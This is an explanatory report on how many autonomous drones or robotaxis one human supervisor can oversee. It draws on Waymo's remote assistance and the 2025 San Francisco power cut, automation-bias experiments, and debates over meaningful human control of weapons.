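In early 2026 the Pentagon released a video of a live-fire test in which one soldier supervised three small attack drones as they struck separate targets at the same time. Chip.pl reports that the drones used Auterion's Nemyx software and that the soldier gave general orders instead of steering them with a joystick. The test was probably the first documented live-fire attack in which one person directed several drones.

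Three drones per supervisor matches the limit that Porat and colleagues found for experienced operators running full drone missions in simulations. The new element was the live warheads, which the customer had put on drones that the operator didn't control directly. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, called this a historic level of trust, but he was promoting his own product, and the customer's trust doesn't show that the soldier could have caught a wrong target. On a test range, the organisers can also keep civilians away and decide what the targets look like, so the software may face few of the ambiguities that misled the Patriot crews.

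In November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on software for its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme, which is meant to let one operator direct larger groups of different types of uncrewed vehicles across multiple domains (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The department launched a competition for the software in January. An officer involved in the programme said the new capabilities would reduce operators' workload and give commanders more options.

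The competition could lead to awards of up to $100 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Companies go through increasingly complex rounds and drop out if they fail to complete one. Operators should be able to give orders by voice or text, for example by describing the effect they want, the limits and the priorities. The software would turn these into instructions for each vehicle and keep the operator informed of what the system was doing and why.

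Evaluators have tested each entry live and assessed whether it reduces the operator's workload, and the department plans to publish results when the competition ends. Lower workload would help, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had only one track to judge and still made the wrong decision. A more demanding test would include targets the operator should reject, such as a friendly vehicle whose identification signal has failed.

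## What do drone delivery and robotaxi fleets show?

While the Pentagon was testing one soldier with three attack drones, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, already had about 43 driverless cars for each remote assistance agent on duty. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

Civil fleets can reach ratios like this because their vehicles have a safe default that needs no human help when the software can't handle a situation. A car can stop or pull over, and a delivery drone can hover, land or fly home. People then deal only with the exceptions. This works well if few vehicles need help at once and the default stays safe while they wait.

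### Delivery drones and Part 108

The United States doesn't yet have a general rule for delivery drone fleets. Under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's line of sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. A pilot also needs a waiver to command more than one drone at a time. Any drone-to-pilot ratio the FAA accepts case by case applies to one company's aircraft, software and procedures, so it isn't a general estimate of how many drones a person can supervise.

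In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, to make drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight routine. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from sites with controlled access. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists further requirements for certifying operators, identifying drones remotely, and detecting and avoiding other aircraft.

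A person supervising 20 distant drones can't look out of a window for small planes, so someone or something else has to prevent collisions. The FAA's proposal would give drones the right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, except for aircraft using an airport or heliport, in the airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas. Drone software would have to avoid aircraft that do broadcast. Many commenters told the FAA that rules that vary from place to place would confuse people.

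At the start of December 2026, the final rule was still under White House review. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA had submitted it on 10 July. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the law requires the agency to issue it by 7 December.

An executive order had set an earlier deadline of 1 February. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay to a government shutdown and a second round of public comments, which the FAA (2026) refused to extend. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, expected the final rule to stay close to the proposal.

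### How a robotaxi gets help

Robotaxi companies have disclosed more about their staffing. When a Waymo car's software can't confidently choose how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote agent. The agent looks at the situation and gives advice, which the software can use or reject. The software drives throughout, and agents don't monitor cars between requests.

About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A special team in the United States handles crashes and works with the police. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team can move a stopped car remotely. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

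The ratio of 43 cars per agent is a poor measure of workload, which also depends on how often rides need help. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If every ride led to one 30-second request, agents would be busy 28% of the time. With three requests per ride, they would be busy 85% of the time, and queues would be common. These request rates are assumptions because companies don't disclose the real ones. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often people intervene, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

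Unlike drone supervisors, remote assistance agents don't have to stay alert for hours watching machines that are working properly. But an agent can help only if the software detects that something is wrong. If it misjudges a situation with high confidence, nothing prompts it to request advice. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove into flooded roads. Another Waymo tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across a freeway to hold traffic back, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

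The human can also make the mistake. Every company told Markey's office that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. This is the reverse of the cockpit experiments, in which students followed wrong instructions from a computer. Neither the person nor the software can reliably catch the other's mistakes if it accepts the other's input without checking it.

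Markey's office was also concerned about connection delays. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second could matter if someone were steering the car remotely, but for a stopped car waiting for advice, it hardly matters compared with waiting several minutes for an agent to become available.

### Does sharing the fleet help?

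Waymo's agents aren't assigned to particular cars. NASA and other aviation researchers use the term "m:N operations" for a group of people (m) sharing responsibility for a larger number of aircraft (N). Queueing theory shows why this arrangement is attractive.

Suppose five supervisors from the 20-drone example combine their fleets, and whoever is free takes the next request. Each person has as much work as before, but a request now waits only if all five are busy:

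| | One person with 20 drones | Five people sharing 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time busy | 67% | 67% |
| Average wait when requests arrive at random | 40 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Longest wait when every drone sends a request at once | 380 seconds | 380 seconds |

Sharing cuts the ordinary wait by 90% but doesn't shorten the wait during a surge, because all five people are busy. A manager who saw only the four-second average might conclude that the team could take on more drones, which would make the next surge worse.

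Sharing also means that the person who answers may never have seen that drone before. If getting oriented adds ten seconds to each 20-second decision, 100 drones create 3,000 seconds of work every ten minutes. That is all the time five people have, so the queue would keep growing. The display therefore has to let an operator who is new to a drone understand its situation almost immediately.

### The San Francisco power cut

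On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may also request an agent's confirmation that it is safe to go. This is a form of approval in which the car stays stopped, the safe default, until the agent answers.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on, out of caution. They had worked in smaller outages, but this time they produced a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog left some cars stopped at junctions.

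The following timeline combines what Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission with city records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights had failed, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours |
| About 15:00 | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power |
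| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rose well above the usual level, and answers slowed down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance set out, but a disabled Waymo blocked its way and delayed it by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspended its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city received the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Reports peaked after the suspension. Cars are still on the road when new rides end, and those returning to a depot may have had to cross more dark junctions.

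Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The SFCTA also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

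Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If each crossing had needed a 30-second answer, the total would have been about 58 hours of work. That would have kept five or six people busy if spread evenly over the 11 hours, but if it had all come in one hour, it would have needed 58 people, most of the roughly 70 that Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. Average workload can therefore be a very misleading guide to staffing. Since a backlog did form, the answers probably took longer than 30 seconds, some cars sent repeated requests, or many agents were busy elsewhere. The published figures don't show which.

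Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so the order in which agents helped them could matter. An agent who treats each car as a separate problem may tell one to go while the car ahead is still waiting for advice. The fan-out formula has the same weakness because it also treats each vehicle separately.

Emergency dispatchers also had to wait in a phone queue. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. Meanwhile, calls to 911 were about 40% above average. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The city already had some warning that the hotline could fail, because dispatchers had struggled to get an effective response from it in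 June 2025.

City records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle. The city believes these numbers are an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also admits it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

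### What Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. The timeline supports him, since the first lights failed about five hours before the surge, and the company didn't suspend the service until nearly an hour after the surge began. But the rule that made cars wait for confirmation was part of the design, and it no longer suited the size of the fleet.

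Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. It told city supervisors that it had given hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first, but it wouldn't tell them the ratio of agents to cars or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

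Reducing the number of requests is a sensible response to a surge, and probably cheaper than hiring enough agents for the worst day. But it removes some human checks. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often agents used to stop them from making mistakes, and Waymo's accounts of the outage don't include this figure.

San Francisco wants the state to require each company to expand its emergency plan as its fleet grows and to test the plan in exercises with the city. Waymo argued that the outage raised no safety issues that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking. Missy Cummings, who ran many of the drone experiments described earlier, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that remote assistance needs regulation. The city's proposal has the advantage of testing the whole organisation,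 including the hotline, when demand for help is highest.

### More fleet failures in 2026

In Wuhan, China, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police blamed a "system failure", according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Nobody was injured, but local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some people were afraid to get out because the cars had stopped on busy roads. Singh reported in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that the city had more than 1,000 of these cars, so perhaps a tenth of the fleet failed together.

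A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered the cars' safe default of stopping where they were. The commentary is not an official investigation, but if it is right, hiring more remote staff wouldn't have helped, because the cars couldn't reach them. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle such failures with their own software instead of depending on remote assistance. In July, San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that China was again authorising robotaxis after a suspension of several months.

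Waymo had further trouble in San Francisco after the 4 July fireworks, when dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waiting was safe for the passengers at first, but the cars could wait only as long as their batteries lasted. A hovering drone would run out of power much sooner.

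On 18 November, some Waymo cars blocked flooded junctions, and the company paused its service at about 11 am, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Five days later, it suspended service before the next storms arrived. City officials had discussed the forecast with the company for several days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suspending service early is better than waiting for requests for help to pile up, because parked cars don't need help or block anyone.

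A power cut, a lost connection, a crowd and a flood each affected many vehicles at once. An operator that expects vehicles to fail independently will underestimate such events. The ratio of vehicles to staff on a normal day is therefore much less informative than how long the last vehicle would wait if every vehicle in a district needed help at once.

### How far does this apply to weapons?

Jamming or bad weather can also make armed drones all need help at the same time. The robotaxi failures are good evidence that such surges in demand for help happen even to companies that have large support teams and face no enemy.

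A safe default is harder to find for weapons. If a supervisor can't review a strike in time, holding fire protects anyone the software has mistaken for a target. But a drone that holds fire still has to land before its battery runs out, and it may be captured if it lands in enemy territory. For a ship under missile attack, holding fire may be the most dangerous option. Commanders also can't usually suspend air defence when they expect an attack, the way a taxi company can suspend service when it expects a storm.

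An enemy can also cause a surge in requests deliberately. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had about five hours' warning between the first traffic lights going dark and the surge. An attacker who knows that drones refer uncertain targets to a human could put out decoys just before the real attack, when the supervisor has least time to spare. If strikes go ahead unless the supervisor vetoes them, the same decoys could cause strikes to happen without review.

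Waymo's solution would be dangerous to copy in armed drones. Its cars can rely more on their own software during a known blackout because a dark traffic light has a standard meaning and a standard rule for drivers. Letting armed drones refer fewer targets to human operators during a surge would remove human checks just when someone may be trying to fool the software.

Borrowing supervisors from elsewhere would be safer. A power cut in San Francisco doesn't affect Phoenix, so a company with a shared team can move agents to the city that needs them. An armed force could do the same with supervisors from a quiet sector, as long as the communication links survived and the enemy didn't attack several sectors at once.

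Otherwise, the force has to limit how many drones can need a decision at once. In the earlier example, targets disappear after two minutes and each review takes 20 seconds, so a supervisor can finish six. If every proposed strike needs a proper review even during a surge, each supervisor should have six armed drones rather than 20, although the supervisor would then be idle 80% of the time on an ordinary day.

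## What makes supervisors better at the job?

If each supervisor oversaw six armed drones instead of 20, every strike would get a proper review, but the same fleet would need more than three times as many supervisors. Designers have looked for remedies that require fewer additional supervisors. Some help a supervisor judge a single recommendation, and others reduce how much the supervisor has to handle at once.

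### Showing how sure the software is

A supervisor who knows only that the software is right 95% of the time has no reason to study one proposal more closely than another. But a clear picture gives the software more information than a blurred one, and a display can show that difference for each proposal.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether pilots use a decision aid better when they can see how confident it is. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and judged the network's accuracy more precisely. They were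 also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. A drone supervisor could correct a bad route in the same way, but could not undo a strike.

Such a display doesn't have to slow the supervisor down. In the 20-drone example, 120 decisions an hour at 20 seconds each take 40 minutes. If the display marked 24 of them as doubtful, the supervisor could spend a minute on each of those and ten seconds on each of the other 96, and still finish in 40 minutes. This works well if most of the errors are among the 24, but a decoy that completely fools the software will be among the 96 and get only ten seconds of attention.

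A single confidence score can also hide why the system is uncertain. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report from a Dutch research project on drone swarms, gives the example of software that sorts disaster casualties by urgency from a distance. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone cause problems for current prototypes, and an operator can't tell from one number which of these is the problem. Longo wants displays to show conflicting data and areas the system can't assess. A drone supervisor who sees "rear half hidden by trees" instead of just "70% sure" knows that another angle might help.

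### Explanations and source data

Software can help supervisors by showing how it reached a recommendation. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* describes an experiment in which a software agent helped people manage several uncrewed vehicles. Participants did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent was wrong in three of every eight. They performed better when the agent was more transparent, with no increase in workload or response time. Earlier research had found that transparency required more time and effort from people.

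The agent was wrong when it left out outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, and participants who could see its reasoning could probably notice the omission. A supervisor looking at a blurred truck may know nothing that the software doesn't, so an explanation may only make the software's label more persuasive. Participants' trust rose with transparency too, and explanations made the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* less averse to the AI's recommendations. People also have far more reason to read explanations from an agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight than from software that is right 95% of the time.

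Source data is a better check because it doesn't depend on the software's reasoning, but people have to take in what they see. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. Software diagnosed the faults, and students could click to see the tank levels, gas flows and other readings behind each diagnosis. At the end of the session the software gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students followed it.

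Six of the 11 students hadn't opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much lower than normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the software and followed the software anyway. A log of which pictures a drone supervisor opened would therefore overstate how many the supervisor had checked.

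### Judging before seeing the advice

A designer could hide the software's label until the supervisor has studied the picture and entered "truck", "bus" or "unsure". This would make it harder to look at the picture without taking it in, and a disagreement with the software would be a signal to look again.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue for deliberate friction of this general kind. They propose "reflection machines", which prompt people to think critically about a decision, and "defeaters", a philosophical term for reasons to give up a belief. They are most concerned about people who know of contrary evidence but defer to the machine anyway, because those people have stopped exercising their own judgement. Only one of the 11 students in the Berlin experiment clearly deferred despite knowing of contrary evidence. For the other ten,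 a plain question such as "What is the nitrogen flow?" might have been enough.

The evidence for this remedy is limited. Nobody in the West Point experiment saw the advice first, so the low error rates can't show how much seeing it later helped. Jovchevski and colleagues make a philosophical argument and report no trial.

Entering a judgement could slow supervisors considerably. If it adds five seconds to each decision, a supervisor of 20 drones is busy 83% of the time instead of 67%, and the average wait in the simple queueing model rises from 40 seconds to 125. Hiding the label for only one decision in five would keep the wait to about 50 seconds. Those decisions could be the proposed strikes, if there are few enough of them. Hiding labels at random would keep supervisors in practice, but it would protect only the decisions that happened to be selected.

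### Training people with failures

Reichenbach and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people check a machine more carefully after it has failed them. They theorised that a failure counteracts the complacency caused by correct recommendations. All the students had practised diagnosing faults by hand and passed a test, and the researchers had warned them to check every diagnosis the machine gave. The machine then gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

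When the software was wrong again at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before (20.4%). The researchers assigned students to groups at random, so this is better evidence for training than the difference between West Point cadets and civilians.

In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for those who had not. They kept checking even as their trust in the software slowly recovered, and they didn't take significantly longer to reach a decision.

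*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. The Berlin result is consistent with that, since two students still made the mistake. But cutting errors by about three-quarters is worth a few hours of training. A more serious problem is that people may apply the lesson only to the kind of failure they have already experienced.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a similar simulation with 24 students, one of whom they later excluded. During training, half of them worked with software that failed to report two of the ten faults. The others only heard that it might fail. In the main session, the software again missed faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis:

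| Failure in the main session | Students who had seen missed faults in training | Students who had only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 18% overlooked it | 80% overlooked it |
| Second missed fault | 18% overlooked it | 22% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters followed it | About three-quarters followed it |

Students who had experienced missed faults learned to watch the system when the software raised no alarm, but not to question its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly but didn't watch more closely when there was no alarm. A drone supervisor would therefore need to practise with both wrong labels and faults that the software misses.

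The group that had only heard a warning caught up after one real miss. Supervisors can therefore learn the same lesson on the job as in training, but with armed drones they might learn it by destroying a school bus. Planting failures in simulated shifts is much safer.

These students followed wrong diagnoses far more often than those in the later experiment. They opened only about 60% of the relevant readings, perhaps because they hadn't had to pass a test of manual diagnosis. Practising the job without the software may matter as much as seeing the software fail.

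### Calling a play

Supervisors need time as well as good judgement. To save them time, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a "playbook" of prepared tactics like those in the OFFSET trial. The supervisor calls up a play and either accepts it as it stands or changes parts of it, for example by keeping one drone at a bridge.

Suppose calling a play takes 10 seconds and changing one drone's part takes 20. Sending out all 20 drones takes 10 seconds if the play fits the situation, and 110 seconds if five drones need changes. Giving each drone its own instructions would take 400 seconds. Someone also has to write and rehearse the plays beforehand, but that work doesn't take time away from urgent decisions.

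*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, cites experiments in which a flexible interface of this kind improved the performance of people supervising several robots in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. In the largest demonstration, the OFFSET trial, prepared plans eased the commanders' work.

Plays fit the situations their designers expected, and an enemy will try to create others. A supervisor who has relied on plays for months may then have to direct drones individually, with little recent practice. Adjustable plays reduce this problem, because the supervisor can change one part without giving up the rest. A play that makes every drone hold or return is also useful when no other play fits. But a supervisor can't use a play to determine whether a vehicle is a truck or a bus.

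### Adding supervisors

Extra people can share those judgements. Whetten and colleagues tested how much a second person adds, using 48 novices. Sixteen worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, mostly married couples. Participants used robots to clear explosives from a set of buildings and the ground around them. Half the individuals and half the pairs had six robots that could detect bombs indoors but needed a lot of steering. The others had those six plus eight that could sweep an area for mines by themselves.

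| Average found in 20 minutes | One person | A pair |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs, with six robots | 5 | 7.1 |
| Mines, with 14 robots | 28 | 30.5 |

Pairs found only 9% more mines than people working alone, and Whetten and colleagues propose two reasons. The first is task saturation. The bomb task had only five buildings to search, so extra robots were of little use. The second is task diffusion. Most of the mines were near the entrances, and once participants had cleared those, the rest were harder to find and mattered less.

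The second person did make a difference elsewhere. In the task with mines, each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than someone working alone, and reported 27% less time pressure. Each also controlled over a third fewer robots. The pairs therefore had spare capacity that they could not use in the task.

Dividing the work by type may also help. In pairs that did this, one person often took the mines while the other searched the buildings. Pairs that divided the mine-sweepers more unequally found more mines, with a correlation of 0.89. But there were only eight pairs, and some of the correlation may reflect the number of sweepers in use, because a pair that runs many sweepers can divide them more unequally than a pair that runs few.

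Whetten and colleagues then used a computer simulation to study the effects of spare capacity. Each robot's performance rose while a person was helping it and fell once it was alone. An operator with free time could help a robot before its performance reached the minimum. Total performance peaked when operators had about half their capacity free. Two operators with five robots each did better than one with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% to account for communication.

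This advantage comes largely from assuming that every robot's performance starts to decline as soon as its operator leaves. A drone that flies well until something unexpected happens wouldn't benefit as much from early help. The simulation also left out human error and the time people need to switch between robots. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount of spare capacity depends on their assumptions.

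The queueing model gives some independent support for giving supervisors spare capacity. If two supervisors share 40 drones and spend a fifth of their time talking to each other, each decision takes 25 seconds instead of 20, and the average wait is 57 seconds, compared with 40 seconds for one person with 20 drones. If the same two people share 20 drones, the average wait falls to about five seconds. Sharing a fleet can therefore lengthen waits when supervisors have to discuss each case, unless there are also fewer drones per person.

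### Taking over when the supervisor is overloaded

Spare supervisors are expensive, and on a quiet day they may have little to do. Adaptive automation is supposed to provide extra capacity only when a supervisor needs it. Sensors measure signs of workload or fatigue, such as brain activity, heart rate, breathing and eye movements. When the software estimates that the supervisor is overloaded, it takes over some tasks, such as choosing routes, and returns them later.

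In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, alerts halved the rate of damage to drones, which suggests that software can usefully detect overload from eye movements and time pressure. But those alerts redirected people's attention and left the decisions to them. A wrong estimate of workload is riskier when the software takes over a task, and some of the estimates in the OFFSET trial were wrong.

Longo objects that operators may be unable to see why control has shifted, which measurement caused the shift or how the system has interpreted their bodies. They may rely on the system too much or lose track of what it is doing, and so be unable to step in. An officer in the 2003 Patriot shootings may not have known which mode the batteries were in, even though the mode wasn't changing automatically.

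The measurements also create a record of the operator, which an employer could collect to prevent fatigue and later use to decide on promotion or discipline. Consent means little when a superior asks for it, especially in an armed force. Longo adds that software trained on typical people may misread someone whose attention works differently and judge a capable operator unfit.

Longo proposes showing operators when and why control shifts, letting them contest or override the shift, and strictly limiting what organisations may do with the data. These measures address different problems, since a clear display doesn't stop an employer from reusing the data. Overriding a shift also takes time and requires another decision from someone who may be overloaded. If the software returns control of ten drones, a supervisor who needs ten seconds to get oriented to each will spend 100 seconds doing so.

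Software could avoid the problem of bodily data by measuring the length of the supervisor's queue instead. An explanation such as "Seven proposals are waiting, so the software is choosing routes" is easy to understand and check. But queue length would not show that a supervisor with an empty queue was exhausted, so measuring it is a better remedy for overload than for fatigue.

### Limiting the machines

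A designer can also use the length of the queue to control how many requests the machines send. The simplest limit is to send fewer proposals, which helped in the replanning experiment by Cummings, Clare and Hart. The drawback is that vehicles follow slightly worse plans for longer.

Ranking proposals by consequence shortens the wait for the decisions that matter most, though it doesn't reduce the total work. Suppose all 20 drones send a request at once, six for strikes and 14 for route changes. If the supervisor takes them in random order, each waits an average of 190 seconds. Taking the strikes first cuts their average wait to 50 seconds and raises the average wait for route changes to 250.

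The screen should rank the drones' requests, because people under pressure may deal with minor ones first, as many of the Tomahawk operators did. The ranking should depend on the proposed action, not on how the software has labelled the target. Otherwise, a bus that the software has mistaken for an empty truck could end up at the bottom of the list.

When the queue is long, drones can hold instead of adding to it. Suppose at most six proposals can be open at once, including the one under review. In the simple queueing model, a supervisor with 20 drones would turn away about 3% of proposals, or four an hour. A supervisor with 15 drones would turn away fewer than one an hour. No proposal would wait behind more than five others, which at 20 seconds each is 100 seconds.

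Turning away proposals means losing some targets, and an enemy could fill all six places with decoys. A limit is still better than a veto countdown that lets unreviewed strikes go ahead, but only if waiting is safe, which it often isn't in missile defence.

### Which remedies have people tested on a busy fleet?

The strongest experiments on wrong advice mostly involved one machine or one picture at a time, while most of the tests with many machines measured something else:

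| Remedy | Machines in the closest test | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | One aircraft | Stalls and estimates of the aid's accuracy |
| Explanations | Several vehicles | Performance when advice was often wrong |
| Judgement before advice | One picture at a time | How often advice changed people's answers |
| Training with failures | One life-support system | Wrong diagnoses followed and faults missed |
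| Playbook | A swarm of about 100, partly simulated | Workload and vehicles deployed |
| Detecting overload | Several simulated drones | Damage to drones |
| More supervisors | 6 or 14 simulated robots | Explosives found and workload |
| Fewer prompts | A group of simulated vehicles | Workload and mission results |

Playbooks, overload alerts, supervisor teams and less frequent prompts were tested under time pressure. The Berlin students also had other tasks to do while a clock showed how long each fault had lasted, but they never had 19 other machines waiting. The evidence for ranking by consequence and automatic holding comes from this report's calculations, not from experiments.

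Training with failures is the best method to test next on a busy fleet, because it greatly reduced errors without slowing people down. Researchers could let one group of supervisors practice with wrong labels and silent faults, give another group only a warning, and then have each person supervise 20 simulated drones. If the system made six wrong proposals an hour, each person would have 12 chances in a two-hour session to approve a proposal they should refuse.

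## When does supervision count as meaningful human control?

An experiment like that would measure how many wrong proposals supervisors approve. Someone would still have to decide how many such approvals are acceptable when the drones are armed, and whether the supervisor is the right person to blame for them. Campaigners, governments and philosophers have argued about this since 2013 under the name "meaningful human control". Much of the disagreement is about whether a person has to exercise that control at each strike, before launch, or earlier, when engineers test the weapon.

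### Where the term comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the term into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It wanted governments to require meaningful human control over each individual attack. In a memo to diplomats that November, it set out what this would involve:

- The people who plan and carry out an attack need enough information about the area, the weapon's effects and the reason for choosing that target.
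- A person has to take a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome.

Requiring a positive action means that a human must approve an attack, not just have the chance to veto it. The information requirement is harder to satisfy. An officer who only checks that a target is male, as one described doing with Lavender, takes a positive action without knowing why the software chose that man. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes similarly wrote in a 2016 paper for Article 36 that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target, with no real awareness of the situation, isn't exercising control.

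### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the term more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They took John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions and extended it to systems that combine people and machines. On their account, such a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

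The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One way to check this is to change a fact and ask whether the system would behave differently. Suppose a commander wants to destroy ammunition trucks without harming children. If the drones would still attack when a school bus took a truck's place, the system doesn't track the commander's reason to avoid harming children.

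A supervisor can make up for the drones' failure to notice a bus only by noticing it. A supervisor who approves every strike adds nothing to tracking, despite being in the loop each time. Drones that reliably avoid striking buses could meet the tracking condition without a supervisor.

Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and recognise that others can fairly hold them responsible. An engineer who knows how often the software mistakes buses for trucks but not where the drones will fly does not meet the condition alone, and neither does an officer who knows the area but believes that the software is almost never wrong.

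The two conditions explain why a button isn't enough for meaningful human control, but they don't include a threshold for how well a system must meet them. No system responds to every relevant reason every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't give an error rate at which tracking fails.

### The American standard

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) uses a different phrase, requiring that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The phrase also appeared in the 2012 edition, and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed an opportunity to clarify it.

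The best defence of the American wording appears in a 2018 paper for the international talks in Geneva. In it, US officials argued that an operator who approves every strike by reflex may control the weapon but exercises little or no judgment. Roff and Moyes had described almost the same operator, but they concluded that control has to include awareness, whereas the US officials concluded that control was the wrong requirement.

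The directive is more specific about design. Operators must be able to see which actions they have to perform and which the system will. Someone apparently lost track of this distinction before a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003. If a weapon can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area, it must break off or request further input from the operator.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which Just Security roughly equates with weapons that have a human in the loop, are exempt. A swarm that chooses which trucks to attack would therefore need the senior review. One that waits for a supervisor's approval probably wouldn't, even if the supervisor spent five seconds on each strike, although the exemption makes sense only if that approval is a real check.

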